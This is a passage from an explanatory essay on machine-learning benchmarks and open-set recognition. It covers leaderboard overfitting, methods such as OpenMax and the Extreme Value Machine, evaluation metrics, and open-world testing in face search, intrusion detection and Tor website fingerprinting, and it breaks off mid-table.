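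Reusing test data can make the results less reliable, so textbooks recommend keeping it locked away and using it once. Machine learning researchers instead published their test data online and used it thousands of times. The loss of reliability is surprisingly small if the systems do not depend on earlier test results. By the formula in the previous section, a test of 10,000 items has a margin of 1.4 percentage points for one classifier, and about 2.3 for 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers, it would be only 2.7 points even for 44,014 of them, the number of submissions for the Netflix Prize.

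Real competitors, however, look at their score, change their system and try again, and in the worst case this ruins the guarantee. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random answers and reverses every set that scores below 50%. Each set is now right on about 50.4% of these questions. Taking the majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each question gives a score of about 60%, although the same method would get 50% on new questions. Avrim Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. That year, the organizers of the ImageNet competition barred a Baidu team for 12 months because it had used at least 30 accounts to get around a limit of two submissions a week.

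Kaggle's competitions offer a good test of whether ordinary competitors do similar damage without meaning to. Like Netflix, Kaggle shows a public ranking during the contest and uses separate data once, at the end, for the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One reason may be that competing systems tend to make the same mistakes, as Horia Mania and colleagues showed for image classifiers in 2019. Testing many similar systems on the same data creates much less opportunity for overfitting than testing the same number of unrelated ones.

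Hardt's most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset built from noisy web data to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When the main network designs of the ImageNet era were trained on ImageNot from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. So the leaderboard had evidently identified better designs, not just better ways of recognizing ImageNet's particular pictures.

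This evidence strongly supports using leaderboards to choose between methods. It counters the charge that years of competition made the rankings meaningless, and it fits the results on new test sets in the previous section. But it does not support the closed-world assumption. Kaggle usually draws its public and final test data from one pool, and ImageNot, like ImageNet, assigns every test image to a class on its list. The evidence therefore shows that rankings carry over from one closed-set test to another. None of these studies tested whether a system that wins on ImageNet is also better at noticing an unknown class.

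Hardt also limits his claim to an era that has ended. Language models now differ in their training data, as the previous section described. Benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, which makes the order less stable. Adding a weak model to such a ranking can change which of the top models comes first, much as a minor candidate can change the outcome of an election.

### Secret attempts, moving tests and disputed meanings

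The 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential rankings of language models. Visitors to the Arena type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

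Private testing undermines the statistical defense because the public doesn't know how many versions were tested. If 27 equally good versions each receive a rating with some random error, the highest rating will on average be about two standard deviations too high. The formula for many classifiers can correct for this luck, but only if the number of versions is known. Kaggle avoids the problem by ranking the finalists again on fresh data. Lotfi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a handful of providers have distorted the rankings that are supposed to guide research.

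Dynamic benchmarks are meant to keep tests from wearing out by continually changing them. People write questions that the current best model gets wrong, developers train new models on these questions, and the process repeats. Facebook launched Dynabench, a platform for this, in September 2020. But Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Hardt proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) that progress under this procedure can stall after only three rounds, and that labeling mistakes worsen the problem. A design in which several rounds of collection and training feed into one another guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run.

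Dynamic benchmarks also relax only part of the closed-world assumption. In one of Dynabench's first tasks, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test data were no longer fixed, because people kept writing harder pairs of sentences, but the model still had to assign every pair one of the same three labels.

Other critics are less concerned with how reliable a ranking is than with what it means. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, borrows the idea of construct validity from psychology, where researchers ask whether an intelligence test really measures intelligence. They write the problem as a short piece of logic:

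$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Drawing a conclusion from the measured scores of a set of models requires assumptions. If the conclusion is only that one model will make fewer errors than another on more data from the same source, the assumptions are the statistical ones from the previous section. If the conclusion is that the model is better at recognizing images in general, researchers must also assume that the benchmark's classes and pictures adequately represent that task. The closed-world assumption is one of the assumptions that people rarely write down. Freiesleben and Zezulka would have researchers state the conclusion first, look for evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

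Companies that publish benchmark results have reasons not to do this. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) studied the benchmarks that AI developers choose to highlight and found that many are presented as measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence, with little attention to construct validity. They are described as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. The study concludes that highlighted benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement. Programs can also easily check answers in mathematics, so the selection mechanism would favor it even without a marketing motive.

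Lotfi and colleagues worry about research that never reaches a leaderboard. Some ideas prove valuable for a purpose their inventors did not have in mind, and these have to survive a period of looking uncompetitive. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of neural networks, which lost ground to support vector machines in the 1990s. Another of their examples, generative adversarial networks, a method of producing realistic images, supports their argument less well. The 2014 paper that introduced the method did not claim to beat existing ones, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. But the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field, so reviewers were at least sometimes willing to look beyond the score.

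The proposed reforms differ on whether evaluation should be unified. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken*, a 2025 paper, compares AI testing unfavorably with school examinations such as the SAT and calls for a single, continually renewed and quality-controlled system of benchmarks. Whoever ran it would have a role much like NIST's in the 1980s, and could keep a supply of unknown classes secret and replace them after use. Lotfi and colleagues want several kinds of evaluation to coexist, with protected venues for work that cannot be compared by a common score. That would make room for researchers who report two numbers or a curve, but would give up the simple comparison that led DARPA to fund speech recognition again.

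## Open-set recognition: the problem and its methods

Some researchers worked on unknown classes even though their results were hard to rank. In this task, which they call open-set recognition, a system has to classify inputs from known classes correctly and flag inputs from unknown ones, usually without training on any examples of the unknown classes.

### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the problem. In its main example, a program learns to recognize dogs from pictures of dogs, birds and frogs, but in use it also receives pictures of owls and raccoons. The program describes each picture by a list of numbers, called features, so each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The training pictures occupy a small part of this space. The rest, far from any training picture, is called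 open space, and the program has no good basis for calling anything there a dog.

Open space risk measures how much of the program's "dog" region lies there anyway. Let $f(x)$ be one if the program labels point $x$ a dog and zero otherwise. Let $O$ be the open space, and let $S$ be a large ball that contains both the open space and the training pictures of dogs. Then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

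The denominator is the size of the whole region labeled "dog", and the numerator is the size of the part in open space. Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as finding the function that minimizes

$$R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ is the weight it gets. A program that calls everything a dog has a high open space risk. But a program that accepts only near-copies of its training pictures does well on both terms and misses most new dogs, so the designer also has to restrict the search to reasonably smooth functions.

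A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time, does badly on the first term. It separates dogs from the other animals with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from both groups. Everything on the dog side counts as a dog, no matter how far away it is. If the boundary runs through the center of a ball of radius $r$ that holds all the training data, and everything between this ball and a larger one of radius $R$ is open space, then the open space risk with $d$ features is $1 - (r/R)^d$. For three features and an outer ball ten times as wide, that is 99.9%, and it approaches 100% as the outer ball grows. A linear classifier's open space risk is called unbounded because the region labeled "dog" is infinite, even though the ratio cannot exceed one.

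Describing real pictures takes many more features. One of the two descriptions Scheirer and colleagues used had 3,780 features, and with that many, an outer ball only 1% wider brings the risk to practically 100%. The ratio is therefore more useful as an idea than as a number to calculate, and Scheirer and colleagues minimized a simpler substitute. Their "1-vs-set machine" adds a second flat boundary behind the dogs, parallel to the first, and accepts only what lies between the two. This excludes a raccoon far behind the dogs, but the space between the boundaries still extends sideways without limit.

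Scheirer and colleagues trained the machine on Caltech-256 and took the negative test pictures from ImageNet. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a program that finds only one of 100 dogs and correctly rejects 100,000 other pictures is 99.9% accurate. They instead used the F-measure, which combines the share of dogs found with the share of "dog" answers that are right. That program's F-measure is about 2%. By this measure, the new machine beat ordinary linear machines by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison.

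### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{target classes} + \text{test classes}}}$$

*OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of benchmarks, includes a common test in which a system learns six of the ten MNIST digits and is then tested on all ten. There are six training classes, six target classes (those the system has to name) and ten test classes, so the openness is $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 13%. Another test in the collection uses small photographs from 20 known and 180 unknown classes, and its openness is 57%.

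The formula can produce a negative openness, as Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) show in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* with an example of 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 test classes. They replace the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 11% in this case and leaves the two results above unchanged. Neither version measures how many test inputs come from unknown classes or how much they resemble the known ones. For a system that reads digits, adding four digits to the test has the same effect on openness as adding four kinds of furniture, although the furniture will be much easier to reject.

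### Models whose confidence fades with distance

One way to bound the region is to make the probability of a class fall toward zero as inputs get farther from its training data. The W-SVM, which Scheirer and two colleagues introduced in 2014, does this with two support vector machines for each class. The first is trained only on examples of the class and estimates whether an input is near them. If it gives a probability of 0.001 or less, the system rules the class out. The second compares the class with the other known classes and produces two probabilities, one that the input belongs to the class and one that it does not belong to the others. The system multiplies these and picks the class with the highest product, or labels the input "unknown" if that product is below a threshold.

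The two probabilities come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Just as averages of many measurements tend to follow a bell curve, extremes tend to follow one of a few distributions. One of these, the Weibull distribution, suits quantities with a limit, such as distances, which cannot be negative. The theory is attractive here because the boundary of a class depends on its most unusual members, not its average ones.

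The method's weak point is its threshold. Its designers recommended setting the threshold to half the openness, which would be about 0.07 for the six digits. Geng and colleagues object that openness is usually unknown in practice. They also doubt that all classes should share one threshold, since some are more spread out than others.

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, built the fading directly into the classifier. For each training picture of a dog, the method takes the nearest pictures from other classes and halves their distances, since a boundary between two pictures would run about halfway. It fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances. The probability that a new picture at distance $r$ still falls on the dog's side is then

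$$\Psi(r) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{r}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ come from the fit. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 3$, the probability is 88% at a distance of 1, 37% at 2 and only 0.03% at 4. The probability of a class is the highest value that any of its training pictures gives, and the system answers "unknown" if no class reaches a threshold. On a dataset of letters with 15 known classes and up to 11 unknown ones, the Extreme Value Machine did about as well as the W-SVM while storing roughly a tenth as many examples.

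The method assumes that the known classes indicate where the unknown ones lie. If the only known classes are dogs and teapots, the half-distances are large, and the region for dogs may well be wide enough to include foxes. Vignotto and Engelke raised the general problem and proposed alternatives to the method in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018). The user must also decide how many neighboring pictures to fit, and the theory gives no rule for this. The best number was 75 for the letters but 33,998 for ImageNet, about half of the training pictures. Rudd and colleagues admitted that half the data would not ordinarily be considered extreme values, but argued that the two numbers are comparable after adjusting for the number of features and classes.

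### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied the same theory to neural networks. Their method, OpenMax, leaves the trained network as it is and replaces only the softmax step:

1. For each class, average the network's raw scores over the training pictures that it classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these pictures is from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The ImageNet experiment used the largest 20.
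3. For a new picture, estimate how unusual its distance is from the average of each top-ranked class. Move a corresponding share of that class's score to an extra class called "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Reject the picture if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a fox raw scores of 5 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. Softmax converts these to a 93.6% probability for dog. If the picture is so far from the average dog that OpenMax moves 80% of the dog score to "unknown", the scores become 1 for dog, 2 for cat, 1 for horse and 4 for unknown. Softmax then gives 81% for unknown and 4% for dog.

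This arithmetic relies on positive scores. The fox photograph in the earlier softmax example scored −5 for "dog" and −8 and −9 for the other two classes. Moving 80% of the "dog" score to "unknown" leaves −1 for "dog" and gives −4 to "unknown", so the probability of "dog" rises to 95%. This may seldom matter on ImageNet, where the top-ranked classes usually have positive scores.

OpenMax compares whole patterns of scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also gets fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales. A "fooling" image, constructed to get a high score for hammerhead, usually lacks this pattern. Bendale and Boult tested the method on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, 15,000 fooling images and 15,000 pictures from 360 categories that the 2012 competition had dropped. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these pictures correctly than the best softmax threshold did, or 4.3% of the total.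 Its F-measure was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine using the same network's scores. But half of the images to reject were fooling images, which OpenMax handled especially well, so the gain on ordinary unknown objects was probably smaller.

The method has the most trouble with unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. A shark of an unlisted species can produce nearly the same pattern as a listed one, so Bendale and Boult also kept a threshold on the winning probability.

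### Thresholds on softmax and raw scores

*A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) reports that later researchers gradually gave up extreme value methods because of the computation involved. Many used a simple threshold instead.

The usual starting point is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Hendrycks and Gimpel. Their method flags an input if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold, and needs no retraining. The rule is the same as Chow's, but applied to a problem that his mathematics excluded. It assumes that networks are less confident about unfamiliar inputs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel found to be true on average for images, text and speech. It fails on pictures like the fox in the earlier softmax example, which got the same 93.6% probability for "dog" as a real dog.

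Those two pictures had highest raw scores of −5 and 5, so a threshold on the highest score can tell them apart. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs producing lower scores overall. Ordinary training does not ensure this, but Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that the network's internal response, from which it calculates the raw scores, tended to be weaker for unfamiliar pictures. The method still fails on a fox with strongly dog-like features.

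Neither threshold limits open space risk in the formal sense. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, so moving further in the "dog" direction only raises the score. Simple thresholds became popular because they worked about as well on test data as methods with better theoretical guarantees.

### How to measure both abilities

Each of these methods gives an input a score and compares it with a threshold. Researchers want to compare methods without choosing a threshold first, so they use measures that cover many thresholds. Suppose a system scores five pictures from known classes and four from unknown ones, with higher scores meaning "more likely to be known":

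| Picture | Class | Score | Named correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Known | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | Known | 0.90 | Yes |
| C | Known | 0.80 | No |
| D | Known | 0.70 | Yes |
| E | Known | 0.40 | Yes |
| F | Unknown | 0.85 | – |
| G | Unknown | 0.60 | – |
| H | Unknown | 0.30 | – |
| I | Unknown | 0.20 | – |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known picture scores higher than a random unknown one. There are 20 possible pairs. A and B each beat all four unknown pictures, C and D each beat three, and E beats two. That makes 16 of 20, so the AUROC is 80%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

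**The false positive rate at 95%** is the share of unknown pictures that the system accepts when its threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the known ones. With only five known pictures, this means accepting all five, so the one hard picture, E, limits the threshold to at most 0.40. The system then also accepts F and G, which makes the false positive rate 50%.

Unlike those two measures, **OSCR**, the open-set classification rate, depends on whether the system names the known pictures correctly. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of known pictures the system both accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown pictures it accepts. In the example, the system misnamed C, so the three pairs that C won no longer count. That leaves 13 of 20 pairs, an OSCR of 65%. The OSCR can never exceed the accuracy on known classes, which is 80% here.

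None of the three measures accounts for how common unknown inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs come from unknown classes, and a system flags all of them along with 5% of the known inputs. Its AUROC is at least 95%, but 495 of its 595 flags, or 83%, are mistakes. When unknowns are this rare, *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) recommends a measure based on precision, the share of flags that are correct.

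### Related tasks

Anomaly detection also separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but it usually treats everything familiar as one "normal" class. A factory camera that looks for damaged bottles doesn't have to tell one kind of intact bottle from another. Geng and colleagues report that treating the known classes as one performs poorly for open-set recognition, because it discards the differences between them.

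Out-of-distribution detection is more closely related to open-set recognition. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term and reused existing datasets to test detectors. A typical test trains a network on one dataset and asks it to flag pictures from another, whereas open-set tests usually divide the classes of a single dataset. If a network is trained on photographs that include dogs, a detector may be right to flag a drawing of a dog as outside the training distribution, but an open-set system should label it a dog because that class is known.

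Many tests mix the two kinds of difference. A network trained on ImageNet's objects may have to flag photographs of places, which differ in both class and appearance, so a high score doesn't establish which difference the detector picked up. The two differences can also interfere with each other. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* tested systems that must find a new class while the known classes also change in appearance. Every method that had fine-tuned a network on the original data did significantly worse when the known classes changed.

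In open-world recognition, which Bendale and Boult defined in 2015, the system also has to learn the new classes. It must detect unknown inputs, choose which to label, get the labels (usually from a person), and update itself. Rudd and colleagues tested the Extreme Value Machine in this setting. It started with 50 ImageNet classes and received 50 more at a time, with up to 200 unknown classes in each test. At every stage, it beat Bendale and Boult's earlier method, which used distances from class averages. But the benchmark supplied the labels for each new group of classes, so it didn't test whether the system could choose useful pictures to label.

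### Results up to 2026

Methods that did well in early tests often did worse in later ones. In 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, which rescales a network's scores and slightly alters each picture before the softmax step. In one comparison, it reduced the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% at a true positive rate of 95%. But when Wang and colleagues ran it on four small open-set tests, its average AUROC was 83.1%, compared with 88.9% for a plain softmax threshold and 90.3% for a raw-score threshold.

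They found a similar problem with Outlier Exposure, which uses a collection of unrelated pictures to train a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for each one. The method was nearly perfect on several small out-of-distribution tests but performed poorly on larger ones. Wang and colleagues attribute much of its early success to overlap between the unrelated training pictures and the test pictures. The old "background" class has the same weakness.

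Several recent methods train the network to put each known class in a tight cluster, well apart from the others, which leaves room for unknown inputs in between. These methods do not try to represent the unknown classes. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) improved four of them by changing label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Its version smooths more for pictures that are easy to classify and less for those close to another class, which pulls the difficult pictures toward their own cluster.

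They tested it on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which both the known and the unknown classes are bird species, aircraft models or car models. In the "hard" tests, the unknown classes resemble the known ones more closely. The table compares an ordinary network with one of the strongest combinations, SmoothOperator added to a clustering method called SpHOR. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary network, softmax threshold: AUROC | SpHOR with SmoothOperator, softmax threshold: AUROC | SpHOR with SmoothOperator, raw-score threshold: AUROC | SpHOR with SmoothOperator, softmax threshold: OSCR |
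|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, easy | 73.2 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 68.3 |
| Birds, hard | 68.4 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| Aircraft, easy | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 77.6 |
| Aircraft, hard | 75.1 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
| Cars, easy | 87.5 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
| Cars, hard | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 79.1 |

The newer training helped most in the easy tests. In the hard bird test, an unknown bird still got a higher score than a known one in more than a quarter of pairs. SpHOR reached 72.2% there without SmoothOperator, so the smoothing added only 0.4 points. The raw-score threshold did slightly better than the softmax threshold in the easy tests and slightly worse in the hard ones, though some of these differences are too small to mean much. All of these networks used ResNet-50, a design from 2015, which makes the comparison of training methods fair, but the results are a poor guide to what the largest models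 of 2026 could do. Networks that are better at naming known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones.

Results can change a great deal with the choice of unknown classes. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) describes a language model adapted to identify types of radio signal. The researchers divided the types into known and unknown in four ways. Their method did well on all four splits, but every competing method did very badly on at least one. On one split, applying a threshold to the raw scores of a conventionally trained model gave an OSCR 31 points lower than training the same model for the open-set task.

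## Why open-set testing stayed marginal, and the fields where it did not

By 2023, researchers had many methods for open-set recognition but no test that most of them used. Sun and Dong's survey of that year covers about 55 neural-network methods for the basic task alone. In April 2024, Papers with Code listed 91 papers and no benchmarks under open-set learning. The image classification page in Papers With Code 2, a rebuilt archive of the site, lists 10,419 papers and 691 benchmarks.

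These counts exaggerate the gap, because much related work goes by other names, such as out-of-distribution detection. There was also at least one attempt at a public contest, an Open World Image Classification Challenge at a leading computer vision conference in 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome OpenSetRecognition list*. Still, *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard test suite with at most 20 known classes, although researchers had been testing ordinary classifiers on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for about a decade.

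In a few other fields, tests with unknowns became normal or at least respectable. Any explanation of why image recognition researchers neglected unknown classes also has to fit what happened in those fields.

### Face search

A face search compares a photograph of an unidentified person with a gallery of people already on file. The gallery is in effect a class list with one class per person. A border agency, for example, may keep photographs of people it has deported. Most travelers are not in the gallery, so a system that always named the closest match would wrongly identify them as people who had been deported.

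NIST, which also ran the 1992 comparison of character readers, therefore tests these systems on both people who are in the gallery and people who are not. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for absent people that return at least one match above a score threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that do not return the right person above the same threshold. NIST fixes the false positive identification rate and compares the miss rates. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, in one such comparison, with a false positive identification rate of 0.3%, 45 of 105 systems had miss rates below 1% on a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots.

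The threshold has a large effect on the results. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes a test in which the gallery contained 12 million people and NIST ran 331,201 searches for people outside it. Without a threshold, as in a closed-set test, the best systems failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. When NIST allowed a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery, the two best systems missed 3 to 5% of enrolled people, and all the other leading systems missed more than 8%.

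Misses increase because the scores of true and false matches overlap. A true match gets a low score if the photograph on file is old or blurred, while a twin or a lookalike gets a high one, and a gallery of 12 million people contains many lookalikes. At a false alarm rate of one in 400, the 331,201 searches produce about 828 false alarms in nearly four trillion face comparisons, or about one in five billion. The two best systems could reach that rate without many more misses, but below it their misses rose quickly.

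For investigations, NIST also reports results without a threshold, because a detective can look through a list of candidates. An automatic airport gate has nobody to review the list, so it needs a threshold.

Later results are better. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, again with false alarms in one of every 1,000 searches. The gallery may have been smaller than in 2021, which could explain part of the improvement. The test was still running in August 2026, when the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its results on a gallery of 12 million.

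Measuring a false alarm rate takes some planning. In NIST's 2015 test of face search in video, nobody knew how many people appeared in the footage, so NIST could count false alarms but couldn't calculate a rate. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) explains that the 2024 test used videos with a known number of people, none of whom were in the gallery. The paper also cites Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which banned the company from using the technology for five years.

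### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detector watches a computer network for attacks, ideally including new kinds. For years, many researchers tested such detectors on data from the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. The training data contained 24 types of attack and the test data added 14 more, which made the test partly open-set. But the scoring used only five categories, normal traffic and four broad families of attack. The new attacks belonged to those same families, so a detector never had to report that an attack was new.

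In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators used so few of the machine learning intrusion detectors that did well in research papers. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding novel ones. Mistakes also do unusual harm in intrusion detection. An online shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but a security analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and a detector that produces many of them soon becomes useless.

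### A base-rate example from website fingerprinting

False alarms are especially damaging when the thing a system looks for is rare. Researchers who study Tor, free software that hides which websites people visit, learned this from an attack called website fingerprinting. An eavesdropper can't read the encrypted traffic, but can measure the size, timing and direction of the data packets and compare these measurements with recordings of known pages.

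Early studies usually assumed that users visited only pages the eavesdropper had trained on, and some identified the right page more than 90% of the time. In 2013 the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* argued that these results said little about real use. In one of its examples, 0.1% of page loads are of censored pages. A classifier recognizes 60% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Out of a million page loads:

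| | Page loads | Flagged as censored |
|---|---|---|
| Censored pages | 1,000 | 600 |
| Other pages | 999,000 | 4,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,595 |

Only 600 of the 5,595 alarms are correct, or about 11%, even though the classifier is right about 99.5% of all page loads.

In general, if $r$ is the share of page loads that are of censored pages, $h$ the share of these that the classifier recognizes, and $f$ the share of other page loads that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

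$$\frac{rh}{rh + (1-r)f}$$

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.06%. A closed-set test can't measure $f$, because it includes no other pages.

False alarms also accumulate. The Tor Project calculated that if a classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of page loads, it will wrongly flag 18% of innocent users at least once within 100 page loads, and 86.5% within 1,000. This assumes that errors are independent across page loads. In practice the same pages tend to trigger them each time, so the true share depends on which pages people visit.

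### How fingerprinting tests opened up

Juarez, Afroz and colleagues measured how well website fingerprinting worked on pages outside the training data in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014). They trained a classifier on the 100 most popular websites and used it to detect visits to the home pages of four of them: Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter. They tested it on those pages and nearly 35,000 less popular sites. The classifier recognized about 80% of visits to the four pages and wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the others.

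If users were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, only 0.4% of the alarms would be correct. That figure is too low for Google and Facebook, which people visit often. In a log of real browsing, the four home pages made up 3.5% of visits, and at that rate about 53% of alarms would be correct. For four less popular pages, which made up 0.5% of visits, the figure is about 13%. (Juarez and colleagues print 0.13%, which is probably a slip for 0.13.) The classifier's error rates are the same in all three cases, so a score for this attack means little without an estimate of how common the target is.

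The classifier did even worse when it had to name the site someone had visited. Juarez and colleagues took 100 addresses from each of three people's browsing logs and tested the classifier four times on each address. It had no way to answer "unknown", and for one person it was wrong 397 times out of 400. They then added a reject option, which removed more than 63% of the false alarms in the main experiment. Even so, if the classifier still recognized 80% of the target visits, the share of alarms that were correct among 30,000 equally popular pages would rise only from 0.4% to about 1%.

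Other assumptions failed too. Accuracy on the 100 popular sites fell below 50% in less than ten days, because the pages kept changing. It fell from 77% to under 10% when users loaded a second page in another tab.

Open-world tests then became a normal part of the field. In 2014, Wang, Cai and colleagues tested a new attack on a large set of pages unknown to the attacker, with particular attention to rarely visited targets. In *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, Wang (2018) argued that attacks had failed in large open-world tests because their designers had tried to catch as many visits as possible, when they should have made the alarms reliable. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) ran the first evaluation on genuine Tor traffic.

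Some researchers now ask how large the world can get before false alarms make an attack useless. According to a summary by Lantern, Walsh and colleagues (2025) estimated that an attack on people watching online videos through Tor could catch half of the target views, with half of its alarms correct, only if there were at most 4.8 million videos. YouTube has about 10 billion. The exact limit is uncertain because it is extrapolated from measured false alarm rates, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 2,000 for the attack to perform that well on YouTube.

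### New species of fungus

FungiTastic, a collection of benchmarks based on photographs of fungi, defines its unknown classes by date. According to its *Open-set Classification* page, the training data contain species that observers had recorded by the end of 2021. The validation data add species first recorded in 2022, and the test data add species first recorded in 2023. A system should label these added species "unknown". The main measure is the AUROC, and the benchmark also reports the share of unknown pictures a system rejects when it accepts 95% of the known ones.

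The date of a species' first record determined whether it counted as unknown, so the makers of the test did not have to choose. They can also repeat the procedure with later records. This is a good but incomplete safeguard against developers training on the unknowns once a test is public. Photographs of a species that is new to the collection in 2023 may have been on the web for years, and DINOv2, one of the networks compared in the benchmark, learned from a very large set of pictures before its training on fungi.

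### Limits on what a system can learn

One explanation for the neglect of unknown classes is that the problem is impossible to solve in general. Zhen Fang and colleagues gave theoretical support for this in 2022 and extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024). They applied Leslie Valiant's model of learning, described earlier, to unknown classes. They derived a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and proved that in several settings it can't hold.

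The difficulty resembles the trade-off in open space risk. A learner that accepts only near-copies of its training pictures rejects most new dogs, but if it accepts more, somebody can choose unknown animals that it will wrongly accept. If nothing limits what the unknowns may be, more pictures of dogs don't remove this problem.

But the theorems depend on conditions, some of which may not hold in practice, as Fang and colleagues point out. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of success. The strict definition requires the same number of examples to be enough for every problem of a given kind. If the number can differ between problems, several cases that are impossible under the strict definition become possible.

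These results poorly explain why open-set testing stayed marginal. They appeared almost a decade after Scheirer and colleagues defined open-set recognition, and by then most benchmarks had long been closed-set. More importantly, a limit on what systems can learn is not a reason to avoid testing them. NIST, for example, published Grother and colleagues' finding that the face-search systems of 2021 could not reach very low false alarm rates without missing many people.

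### Whether a better classifier is enough

Vaze and colleagues gave a more practical reason to do without separate open-set tests. They found that classifiers better at naming known classes are also better at rejecting unknown ones. If that is generally true, an ordinary leaderboard already ranks systems in roughly the order that an open-set test would.

They began with the standard small tests, using a simple softmax threshold and two versions of a specialized method called ARPL. For each method and dataset, they divided the classes into known and unknown in five ways, then compared accuracy on the known classes with AUROC, which measures how well the method separates known from unknown. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This probably overstates the relationship, because it combines results from easy and hard datasets. Both tasks are easy with handwritten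 digits and hard with photographs of 200 kinds of object, so the two measures would be correlated even if neither depended on the quality of the classifier.

Their ImageNet experiment doesn't have this weakness, because every network used the same classes. Across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99, though that result comes from only five networks.

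The strongest evidence is an experiment that took the small network researchers normally used for these tests and trained it longer, with more varied images and other standard improvements. The experiment also replaced the softmax threshold with a threshold on the highest raw score. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Test | Softmax threshold, earlier result | Best specialized method | Raw-score threshold, better training |
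|---|---|---|---|
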